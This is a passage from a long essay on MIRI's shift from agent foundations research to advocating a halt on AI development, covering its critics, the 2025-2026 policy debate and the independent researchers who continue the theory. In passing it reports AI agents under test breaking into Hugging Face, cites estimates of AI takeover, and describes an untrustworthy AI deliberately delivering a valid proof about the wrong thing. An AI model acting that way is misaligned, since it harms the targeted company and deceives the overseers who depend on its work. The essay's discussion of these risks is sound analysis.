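MIRI's leaders don't want AI development to stop forever. In the same update, Bourgon cited an essay by Soares and wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if people never built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The halt is supposed to end when researchers understand enough to continue safely, but it is unclear who would decide that they do. Bourgon conceded that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to go on. This is harder than an ordinary regulatory problem because, as the 2017 programme showed, researchers can feel steadily less confused while their work is failing. A government would need a better test than the researchers' sense that they now understood, and MIRI has never said what results would be enough.

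### Enhancing people before aligning AI

Soares has suggested that researchers could avoid this last problem if they stopped trying to build AGI from scratch and worked instead on making people more intelligent, or on whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). He thinks the risks would be far lower and that it would be much easier to tell whether the work had succeeded.

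He and Yudkowsky also want this because, according to a footnote in the update, both believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They think people should first enhance their own minds and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Others at MIRI have different levels of hope, according to the same footnote.

This gives up most of the tractability claim regardless of timelines, because that claim was about today's researchers. The footnote doesn't quite rule out that they could succeed with unlimited time, and Bourgon's mention of a multi-generational effort suggests that he, at least, thinks ordinary researchers might eventually succeed. But the old confidence that a few good mathematicians and programmers could do it before the deadline is gone.

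The change is also hard to reconcile with Soares's infinity example, in which good concepts, once found, matter far more than intelligence. Soares can reply that finding the concepts may take more intelligence than using them. That may be right, but it is a claim about how hard this particular problem is, and the evidence for it is mostly that a few dozen people failed to solve it.

One reader of the January 2024 update argued that this was too little evidence. By the reader's count, only about ten to twenty people had ever developed their own approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they supposed light to travel through, because they assumed that something must be absolutely at rest. Even Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, who had many of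 the key ideas of special relativity, never took the last step. Einstein did, and progress that had seemed impossible then came quickly. The reader thought that ordinary people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and that MIRI might be mistaking the limits of its own assumptions for the limits of human thought.

It is a fair criticism of MIRI's confidence, but a poor basis for expecting success within a decade. Einstein's case is famous because the breakthrough came. Many questions in philosophy have stayed open for centuries despite the work of people with very different assumptions, and nobody can say in advance whether alignment will be like them. The chance of a breakthrough might be enough to justify funding a few unusual researchers, but someone deciding whether to allow AGI would want better odds.

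The plan to enhance people first also makes the halt longer. A reader commenting on the update on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted a scenario in which the world holds off powerful AGI until it develops intelligence augmentation or uploading. Others have discussed "superbabies", children whose parents or doctors select or edit their genes for intelligence. No safe method for this exists yet, and even if scientists had one tomorrow, the first such children would need about twenty years to grow up before they could start working on alignment.

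It is also unclear whether cleverer people would be easier to trust. In June 2024 a reader of MIRI's newsletter worried about "an alignment problem for superbabies". People often feel contempt for those they consider stupid, and they keep chickens in factory farms. Children who learned that somebody had designed them, and who then faced envy and discrimination, might not grow up feeling kindly toward everyone else. The worry is less serious than the one about AGI, because enhanced humans would share most of their biology and upbringing with other people, and a trained neural network does not. Enhancement would still bring its own difficulties, though MIRI's update mentions only that the risks are far lower.

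### If a halt buys time, why stop supporting the research?

The departure of the agent foundations team prompted a sharper objection from a reader, who wrote under MIRI's June 2024 announcement that a halt is valuable because it gives people time to do something. Since MIRI thought somebody had to solve these problems for the future to go well, the reader asked, why wouldn't it even act as financial host to the people working on them? The reader added that this applied even if MIRI was counting on enhanced humans, since it would presumably want to give them as much earlier work as possible.

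Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more. Its leaders collectively had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he personally thought it was good that agent foundations research existed. As he saw it, MIRI now mainly tried to make a halt more likely and to improve general understanding of the situation, in case this helped someone come up with a better idea. It remained open to any promising project that suited it, whether or not the project was alignment research and whether or not it needed a halt to be useful.

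This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it changes the reason for the decision. MIRI's announcement had said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results in the time available. A successful halt would extend that time, perhaps by decades, so time alone can't explain why the work would still be useless. Bensinger instead cited a lack of hope in agent foundations in particular. If the leaders doubted that this research would ever lead to the needed concepts, they had a good reason to stop funding it, but they would also have lost faith in the kind of deconfusion that MIRI had pursued longest and published most on. Another reader asked Bensinger what alignment work he thought would be valuable enough to support, and the discussion contains no answer.

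A different critic in the same discussion proposed that MIRI should try to maximize the product of two things, the length of the delay and the rate at which people gain insights into alignment. If r is the number of useful insights a year and d is the delay in years, the delay yields

$$\text{extra insights} = r \times d$$

A delay of a year in which nobody learns anything achieves nothing by this measure. The critic is right about that, but the formula applies to the whole world, and MIRI is a small part of it. Suppose the departure of a few researchers would lower r by 2%, while the same effort put into advocacy would raise the expected d by 5%. Moving the effort then leaves the world better off:

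$$0.98 \times 1.05 = 1.029$$

Neither side knows the real percentages, since nobody has measured either effect. In this case the researchers kept working and looked for other support, so the loss to r may have been smaller than the loss to MIRI. One reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the team would be better off as a separate organisation. It could then raise its own money and set its own agenda, instead of depending on leaders who had little hope in the work.

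Soares's own view of research makes the objection harder to dismiss. If the work is as serial as he thought in 2018, a government that got its halt in 2030 couldn't make up for lost years by hiring a thousand people in 2031. It would need a group that had kept working. A five-year gap in the research would be tolerable if the halt lasted forty years, but it would matter a great deal if the halt broke down after ten, and MIRI can't be confident of getting the longer one.

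### MIRI's position since 2025

MIRI has since put much more work into what a halt would involve. In May 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, that compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI. In one, governments regulate about as lightly as they do now. In another, countries use sabotage and threats to slow each other down. The team judged that every course carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except the one in which governments build an off switch and then halt development.

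In November 2025 the team followed this with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities while letting people keep using current, safe applications. The agreement is meant to last until AI development can go ahead without the risks of extinction, war and misuse that the paper lists, so it is open-ended, like the policy of January 2024.

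The public campaign centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first part explains why AI is dangerous, the second tells a story of how disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. The reviewer thought MIRI was betting that the public had tired of carefully tested messages and would respond to a blunt one. The book became a bestseller. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that its admirers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress.

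Bourgon testified to the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, and MIRI (2025) reported that its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington. That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors, more than half of them new, gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. So the pivot hasn't driven away MIRI's supporters, and lack of money no longer explains why it does little alignment research.

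MIRI hasn't softened its view of the argument. It now calls halting AI development until somebody solves alignment "the only reasonable response" to the danger. Elsewhere it has tied the danger to timing, writing that smarter-than-human AI would bring an unprecedented catastrophe if developers built it this decade. In 2026 its writers started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. By the autumn MIRI had compiled a memo of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China was willing to discuss international rules for AI. It announced in its autumn newsletter that "the global conversation on AI has begun".

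### The prospects of a halt

That conversation began in earnest after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in an essay. Within days the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed him.

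Few of these people were asking for the halt MIRI wants. According to the letter, a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so everyone would have to slow down together and be able to check on the others. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that the letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. They wanted the ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could use many of the same tools to enforce a halt, so the letter is useful to MIRI.

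The difference stems from the necessity claim. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which several companies would approach superintelligence slowly and safely over perhaps a decade. That plan makes sense if careful developers can learn what they need along the way. But someone who thinks these developers lack the basic concepts could expect the same outcome from ten cautious years as from one reckless year. Support for pacing therefore isn't support for MIRI's argument, and if pacing seemed to work, it could weaken the case for a halt.

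Governments have so far agreed only to measures weaker than either. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Townhall reports that the companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in "'Robust Internal Control'" (September 2026). Around the same time, the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, according to the 29 September issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The dialogue and the outside evaluations could both be early steps toward a treaty, but neither requires anyone to stop training more powerful systems.

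A few politicians want to go further than MIRI. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and others introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). A law in one country wouldn't be a halt in MIRI's sense, but it would put the United States in a stronger position to ask China to accept the same restrictions.

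The bill's chances depend on arithmetic in Congress. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November 2026, according to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted for a ban, its supporters would still need

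$$67 - 56 = 11 \quad \text{and} \quad 290 - 250 = 40$$

Wiblin thinks it would be pretty hard to get rules through both chambers of Congress at the present level of concern, at least without weakening them until they did little. He thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as whistleblower protection and perhaps a legal "kill switch", which sounds close to the off switch that MIRI proposes as a fallback.

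The public is more favourable than Congress. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A September poll, which Townhall mentions without naming the pollster, found that a majority supported an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. However, people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, and Wiblin ranks AI only about fourth or fifth among the reasons for how people voted.

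An international agreement faces further obstacles. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that nobody yet has the technology to check with confidence that China has stopped. The second problem is more serious. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but no government will rely for decades on a promise it can't check. MIRI's memo on China doesn't help much here, because public statements that a country is willing to talk are easy to make, and anyone looking for them would find them whether or not the country would accept inspectors in its data centres.

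Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and leads the Alignment Research Center. He is less confident of doom than MIRI, but still puts the chance of an AI takeover close to 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. He also explains why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. His position suggests that some people who take the danger almost as seriously as MIRI does would not support its treaty.

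A halt of the kind MIRI wants therefore looks unlikely in the next two years, though much less far-fetched than it did in January 2024. A disaster is probably the most likely route to one. Harris and his brother Edouard expect an AI incident with a real death toll to get Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate, and they want the United States to have the means of enforcement ready by then. MIRI made the same point in 2024, writing that early policy work could prove useful after a major AI disaster that fell short of extinction. The Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody, was a mild test of this idea. Within about ten weeks, it led to a letter, a voluntary accord and many speeches. A worse incident might lead to a treaty, but if frightened governments signed it in a hurry, it would more likely last for months or a few years than for the decades MIRI thinks researchers need.

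## Researchers who continue the foundational work

After MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024, several people inside and outside the institute advised Abram Demski to continue roughly the same work, and he took their advice. That August he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the bottleneck in AI safety "continues to be our confusion about many of the relevant concepts", and gave human values as an example. Demski and the researchers who think like him accept the necessity claim, or something close to it, but reject MIRI's verdict that this kind of research can no longer succeed in time.

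### Demski's work on trust

Demski still works mainly on tiling agents, the old MIRI question of when an agent can trust a successor it can't predict in detail. He wants to know when an AI system that can change itself will keep the properties that make it safe, and when people are justified in trusting an AI system.

Demski has published two papers on this since leaving. In the first, "Understanding Trust", the agent has a special set of actions that modify it, and it knows exactly what each one does. In the second, "Communication & Trust", any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent has to estimate the probability. This is closer to the situation of an agent that is part of its world, since a robot that walks through a puddle may damage its circuits without choosing to modify itself. In his *Understanding Trust project update* from January 2026, Demski called the second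 version an incremental improvement.

Demski has more hope for condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. Demski thinks it might soon let researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) in a way that survives a change in the AI's basic categories. Chemists went through such a change when they stopped thinking of water as an element. An AI with goals about water would need some way to carry those goals over to its new categories.

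According to his profile at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Demski doesn't think testing can replace this work. A safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe, and observed patterns are harder to rely on when intelligent agents can deliberately break them. For example, a guard's record of catching shoplifters is weak evidence that he would catch a thief who has studied his rounds. Demski has also begun to guess what advice for engineers his theory would eventually lead to, so that people can try the guesses on today's language models. He describes this work as more speculative.

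### Garrabrant and Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant also left to work independently. In December 2024 he, Eisenstat and four co-authors published a paper on factored space models, which can describe cause and effect even when some variables completely determine others. For example, the pixels of a picture determine the position of an object in it. The standard method, which draws causes as arrows between variables, works poorly in such cases.

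An earlier theory of his, Cartesian frames, shows more simply what he is trying to do. He published it in 2020, while he was at MIRI. In AIXI, the boundary between agent and environment is fixed from the start. Garrabrant instead began with a set W of possible worlds and let the theorist draw the boundary in different places. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of ways the rest of the world could be, and a function that combines them:

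$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

A Cartesian frame amounts to a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. Two tables might contain the same worlds but treat different things as the agent, such as a woman in one and the company she works for in the other.

Garrabrant could define observation and control from the table, although the definition mentions neither. The agent can ensure rain if some row contains only rainy worlds, and prevent it if some row contains only dry ones. It controls the rain if it can do both. It can observe the rain if, for any two of its options, it has a third that has the same result as the first when it rains and as the second when it doesn't. For example, if it can take an umbrella or leave it at home, it must also be able to take the umbrella if it rains and otherwise leave it at home.

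It follows that no agent can both control something and observe it. Suppose one option guarantees rain and another guarantees dry weather. If the agent could also observe whether it rains, it would have the option "if it rains, do what guarantees dry weather, and if it is dry, do what guarantees rain". Under that option, it would rain exactly when it didn't rain, which is impossible.

An agent's own choice is a fact about the world, but the agent can't simply look it up before choosing. This causes trouble in the theory of embedded agents, and Garrabrant's result makes it precise. Cartesian frames therefore pass the first test of deconfusion, since people can now state something they couldn't state before. They have done less well on the test of making the next problem easier. The result doesn't repair the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which went wrong while proving things about its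 own choice, and it doesn't help an engineer decide which table fits a trained network. Garrabrant moved on within a year to finite factored sets, the forerunner of his 2024 paper.

### Kosoy and infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which aims to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. She was never as closely tied to MIRI as Demski and Garrabrant were. In August 2020 she and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, which deals with an agent too small to model the whole world it lives in.

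Suppose every second digit in a long stream is 0, and the digits in between come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. Each of an ordinary Bayesian agent's hypotheses must describe the entire stream, so none of them is true, and the agent has no guarantee of learning even the easy half. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. The hypothesis "every second digit is 0" becomes the set of all probability distributions in which that holds, whatever the other digits are.

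To choose an action a, the agent considers the least favourable distribution p in its set C and picks the action that does best even then:

$$\max_a \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[U \mid a]$$

where U measures how good the outcome is. Imagine a greenhouse controller that knows only that the chance of frost tonight is between 10% and 40%. Heating costs $20, and frost in an unheated greenhouse does $100 of damage. In the worst case, leaving the heating off has an expected cost of 0.4 × $100 = $40, so the controller turns it on. A controller that had settled on a single figure of 15% would have expected to lose only $15 and left it off.

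Much of this is older than infra-Bayesianism. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with naming such a set of probabilities a "credal set" and Peter Walley with a general theory built on these sets. The harder problem is learning from experience which set is right. A learner that succeeds does about as well as the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. If the true hypothesis guarantees 60 points a round, the learner eventually gets about 60, although someone who knew everything about the world might get 90. This is a modest standard, but an agent can meet it in a world it can't fully describe.

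Partial hypotheses may also help when several agents learn about each other. If two agents each need an exact model of the other, including the other's model of them, neither can be big enough to hold it. According to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, the theory leads to a version of updateless decision theory, one of the decision theories developed around MIRI. Applications to embedded agency are more speculative.

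The research has continued steadily. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory of how quickly infra-Bayesian agents can learn. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and its title states its conclusion.

Kosoy has also started on a different problem, which bears directly on the weakness of logical induction, namely that no computer can usefully run it. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, gave algorithms that use little time and memory to predict the next symbol in a highly repetitive sequence. One of them makes few mistakes if a short list of joining rules can produce the sequence. For example, eleven rules are enough to write the 2,048 letters of "ab" repeated 1,024 times. The first joins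 a to b, and each of the other ten doubles the result.

She followed it with *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) in July and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) in September. The third paper's subtitle describes the difficulty well, as "a tradeoff between efficiency and expressivity". The algorithms are fast because the patterns they look for are simple. Kosoy hopes that a theory of how learners exploit such structure will explain why deep learning works, or lead to competitive alternatives with strong guarantees. MIRI wanted something similar from its 2017 programme, but Kosoy's theorems are public and anyone can check them.

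### Money and people

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, Kosoy reported that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in a year. The money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. MIRI's leaders were therefore still funding some theoretical work. The request for money to add a third researcher to Kosoy and Appel's team raised nothing.

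While MIRI was changing direction, Appel took a job with a sister project of ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research. ALTER admitted in a mid-2024 report that Kosoy's agenda had produced "no additional concrete outputs" in the previous six months, so the papers since then are an improvement. Demski has lived on grants and donations that cover his research through 2026, and he has asked for money for 2027.

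The wider field is small but active. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced a five-day agent foundations conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Dellago and others have started AIXI Labs, which will use the theory of AIXI to argue that superintelligence is dangerous and to design protections against it. AFFINE, where Demski is now a research scientist, ran a month-long seminar for 30 people in 2026. The organisers discouraged participants from trying to produce results because they thought pressure for quick results pushes newcomers toward easier, less important problems.

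Far more money may go to theory that stays close to neural networks. Sequent, a nonprofit launched in 2026 and since renamed Resolution, wants to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in mathematics to work on a theory of how networks learn. They want reasons for confidence in a system before anyone trains it, much as Soares did, but they plan to combine theory with experiments. Agent foundations is a small part of their planned research. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the organisation offered him a post in agent foundations, then withdrew it for fear that his public political views would make it harder to recruit others.

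### What a small field's failure proves

Under MIRI's January 2024 update, the reader who compared alignment researchers to physicists looking for the ether had estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions. A little arithmetic shows why the assumptions matter. If each of n independent approaches has a chance p of success, the chance that they all fail is

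$$(1-p)^n$$

If fifteen independent approaches each had a 10% chance of success, all of them would fail about 21% of the time, compared with about 86% if each had a 1% chance. Failure is thus about four times as likely on the pessimistic view, which is a good reason to become more pessimistic. But if the fifteen people shared so many assumptions that their work amounted to four independent attempts, the figures would be 66% and 96%, and the failure would be only weak evidence for pessimism.

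Nobody knows the real number of independent attempts. Still, the calculation supports the reader's conclusion that MIRI's record doesn't show the problem to be hopeless, and the resulting recommendation to fund more people who think differently from each other. It gives no reason to think that the next approach will work. Another reader had argued with MIRI since 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and suspected it was now overconfident about how hard alignment was.

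The comparison with physics also supports a second argument, that conceptual progress often comes suddenly. The first reader wrote that to outsiders it tends to look as if somebody is "doing some weird thing over there" until the finished work appears and everyone understands. Besides Einstein, the reader mentioned Isaac Newton's year of wonders and Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

These examples are less encouraging for anyone with a deadline. Darwin had the idea of natural selection by 1838 and published the *Origin* in 1859. Newton began working on gravity in the 1660s and published the *Principia* in 1687. The ideas seemed sudden to people who hadn't watched them develop. If alignment is similar, someone may already be close to an answer that nobody else recognises, but a researcher who starts today could easily need twenty years.

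### Preparing theory for someone else to finish

A theory can be worth starting even if the people who start it have no time to finish it. Governments might agree to a halt that gives researchers extra years, or AI systems might take over the research. The reader who drafted an open letter against closing the agent foundations team wanted the theory to be ready for "a possible AI assisted research window". Both could also happen together, since the draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team would let theorists keep working during a halt with any AI assistants that already existed.

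In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that people can direct an AI researcher only as well as they understand the subject. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory would help them tell the AI what to work on and recognise a good answer. Without a theory, they would have to rely on the AI's judgement. Even research that would take unaided humans decades could therefore be worth starting a few months before such systems arrived.

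Nesov's readers raised several objections. Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines still cut the value of such research by about a factor of ten, because it takes time away from governance and the safety of existing systems. He added that a flawed theory might mislead the AI systems doing the research, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing their work will matter. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to order the AI systems to pursue the theory, which AI companies won't do if their leaders don't respect it. John Wentworth, himself a theorist, replied that companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, so outsiders can direct the research.

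Thane Ruthenis doubted that companies would keep selling access to their models once the models became useful for cyberattacks. He was partly right. Sequent's founders now expect some of the most advanced models to stay out of general use for long periods, which is one reason they give for building an organisation large enough to afford good security. Kosoy's group of two or three people would find good security much harder to afford.

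### Proofs and definitions

The results of 2026 give Nesov's argument its first serious test. AI systems have begun to do original mathematics. Sequent's founders give the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which AI recently disproved. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The founders add that the recent successes on Erdős's problems came from running AI on a large set of well-defined questions. These few successes suggest that proofs are getting easier to produce, though they don't show that producing them is easy yet.

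Open-ended research may be harder to automate. AFFINE's organisers expect AI systems to keep improving fastest at problems that are already clearly stated, because good answers to those are easier to recognise and reward. They don't expect them to keep track of the philosophical subtleties in a field whose questions are still unsettled. This is a forecast by people who run a theory seminar, but it fits the kind of mathematics that Sequent's founders describe.

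Theorists have long held that finding the right concepts is the hard step. Sequent's founders write that the hardest part of mathematics "may be choosing good definitions", and that AI systems still lack the judgement of the best human researchers. AFFINE's organisers likewise expect progress to depend on people who can find the right questions.

In Cartesian frames, the proof that an agent can't observe what it controls takes a few lines, and a current AI system could probably find it in seconds. Garrabrant's contribution was to define observation and control so that there was something to prove. Logical induction needed much harder proofs, but there too the important step was thinking of a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

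If that is right, cheap proofs can speed theorists up only so far. Let q be the share of a project's time that goes on proofs. Even if AI systems made every proof free, a project that would have taken T years would still take

$$(1-q)\,T$$

If q is 40%, for instance, ten years of work shrinks to six. Nobody has measured q for agent foundations, and it probably differs a lot between Kosoy's work and Demski's.

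But the formula leaves out how proofs help researchers choose definitions. Before logical induction, researchers knew many of the properties they wanted but had no single definition that produced most of them. With a fast and reliable prover, a theorist could find out in hours instead of months which properties followed from a new definition. Most definitions would fail, but the theorist could try many more of them. Demski's recent experience is some evidence that this help is real, though it is only one researcher's judgement of his own progress. AFFINE quotes him as saying that "Claude 4.8" had passed a tipping point for him, so that he could "just keep going and keep making progress".

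AFFINE's organisers think people will struggle to check conceptual work that they couldn't have done themselves. A computer can verify a formal proof even if an untrustworthy AI system wrote it, but it can't verify that the definitions capture what people mean by "agent" or "safe". An AI system could therefore give its users a valid proof about the wrong thing, either deliberately or through carelessness.

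## Critics who deny that deconfusion must come first

Demski, Kosoy and the organisers of AFFINE disagree with MIRI about what researchers can still achieve, but they agree that people need better concepts. Other critics think developers can make AI systems safe without first working out what agency is.

Daniel Dewey and Richard Ngo raised two of the main objections in 2017 and 2018, while MIRI was expanding its research, so they were not arguing from hindsight. Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" in 2022, after MIRI had admitted that the 2017 programme had largely failed, but his argument doesn't depend on that failure. Only Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, uses MIRI's retreat as part of his argument. He had objected to MIRI's plans long before the retreat, and he sees its later pessimism as a new form of the same fault.

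### Four cases for agent foundations

These critics were not all attacking the same argument, and the four cases that Rice and Manheim distinguished help to separate their targets.

| Case | What the research has to deliver | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that helps with safety | Dai |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agency, with or without an exact theory | Soares, Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Demski |
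| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one advanced system that people understand | Demski, in part |
| Prediction | A theory from which people can tell roughly what any advanced system will do | John Wentworth |

Demski's support for precise specification is only partial, because he said he expected people to one day be able to build agents from the ground up but did not claim to be working on this. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was promising it.

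They put the last two cases in logical notation. With P(x) meaning that people can understand and predict an AI system x well enough to trust their account of it, the choice is between some advanced system and every one:

$$\exists x\, P(x) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \forall x\, P(x)$$

Rice and Manheim then combined the three ambitious cases into one condition for agent foundations to be a promising way to make AI safe. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", it is

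$$A \wedge \neg L \wedge \bigl(I \vee (F \wedge U) \vee R\bigr)$$

A means that alignment matters, and L means that safety research on machine learning is likely to succeed. I means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help. F means that researchers can find a precise theory, U means that developers can use it, and R means that researchers can find a precise theory that predicts any agent.

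Dewey mainly doubted U. Ngo's objection counts against F and R but not I. Christiano's objection is the most far-reaching, because if L is true, the whole condition fails however good the theory is. Dai's charge of overconfidence is a reason to trust MIRI's estimates of all these claims less, though it doesn't show that any of them is false.

Deconfusion research can be useful without having to come first. Dai argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions could fail. He also worried that such research might speed up AI more than it improved safety, and gave this as a reason he had stopped doing it.

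### Dewey's doubts about applying the theory

Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety when he wrote *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. He fell back on a simple one, that people who don't know how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

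He agreed with much of this, including that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they have a description of what it is doing that gives them confidence. But he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide one.

MIRI was looking for axioms that completely describe some part of good reasoning. Dewey couldn't find a case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this supported a much weaker claim than MIRI's. He also reasoned that if advanced AI would resemble the systems of 2017, some of the theory should already apply to those systems. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor and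 still learn nothing about how the network could fail.

Dewey's other reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and came away thinking the research had little potential compared with other safety work. Dewey didn't think the reviewers had simply misunderstood it, since they described the papers accurately and some found parts impressive. But he admitted that a lack of support can be misleading, because MIRI's decision theory looked to him like a significant advance in philosophy, and few philosophers had taken it up either.

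Dewey estimated that if agent foundations reached a high level of maturity and people did little other alignment research, the theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI in time. When he allowed for other research, he lowered the estimate to about 10%. So even where the theory would have helped on its own, he thought there was roughly an even chance that something else would make it unnecessary.

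He objected to treating the research as a precondition, but he still wanted funders to support some of it, because few others would pay for it and a 10% chance of helping was worth having. He thought MIRI's size at the time was about right.

Soares replied in the comments that AIXI was a poor test. He said it had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, and he preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian arguments help justify machine learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help similarly. As an example of a small early mistake with lasting consequences, he cited the choice by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Errors in finding where a text ends have been a major source of security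 holes ever since.

A reader called Kaj suggested a more modest way the theory might be useful. When several processes in a computer share data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to state exactly what they want, for example that a process which requests a resource will eventually get it. This makes the part of the program that handles sharing much easier to get right, even though the logic doesn't describe the whole program.

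Kaj's comparison shows that an incomplete theory can be useful, which fairly answers Dewey's emphasis on *complete* descriptions. But programmers who use temporal logic know which part of their program is the process and which is the resource. Anyone applying a theory of agency to a trained network would first have to find the agent's beliefs and goals among billions of unlabeled numbers.

Dewey's 20% was an estimate of how useful the theory would be if it matured. It never matured, so MIRI's retreat doesn't test that estimate. His reasoning about what AI would look like has held up well. Much of his remaining hope for the theory depended on the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the machine learning of 2017, but the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. An early contributor to agent foundations, whose idea underlies a well-known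 result on cooperation between programs, wrote in 2026 that the field was an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy but had little connection with aligning the AI now under development.

Dewey had more hope for systems that learn to reason from human examples and approval, and thought it would be very surprising if early advanced AI couldn't use this approach. Developers later used human feedback widely. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on it to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without that training. This is only a partial success for Dewey, because a person who rates a finished answer doesn't check the reasoning steps behind it. He wanted people to approve those steps, so that a very harmful decision would have to pass through a series of steps they endorsed.

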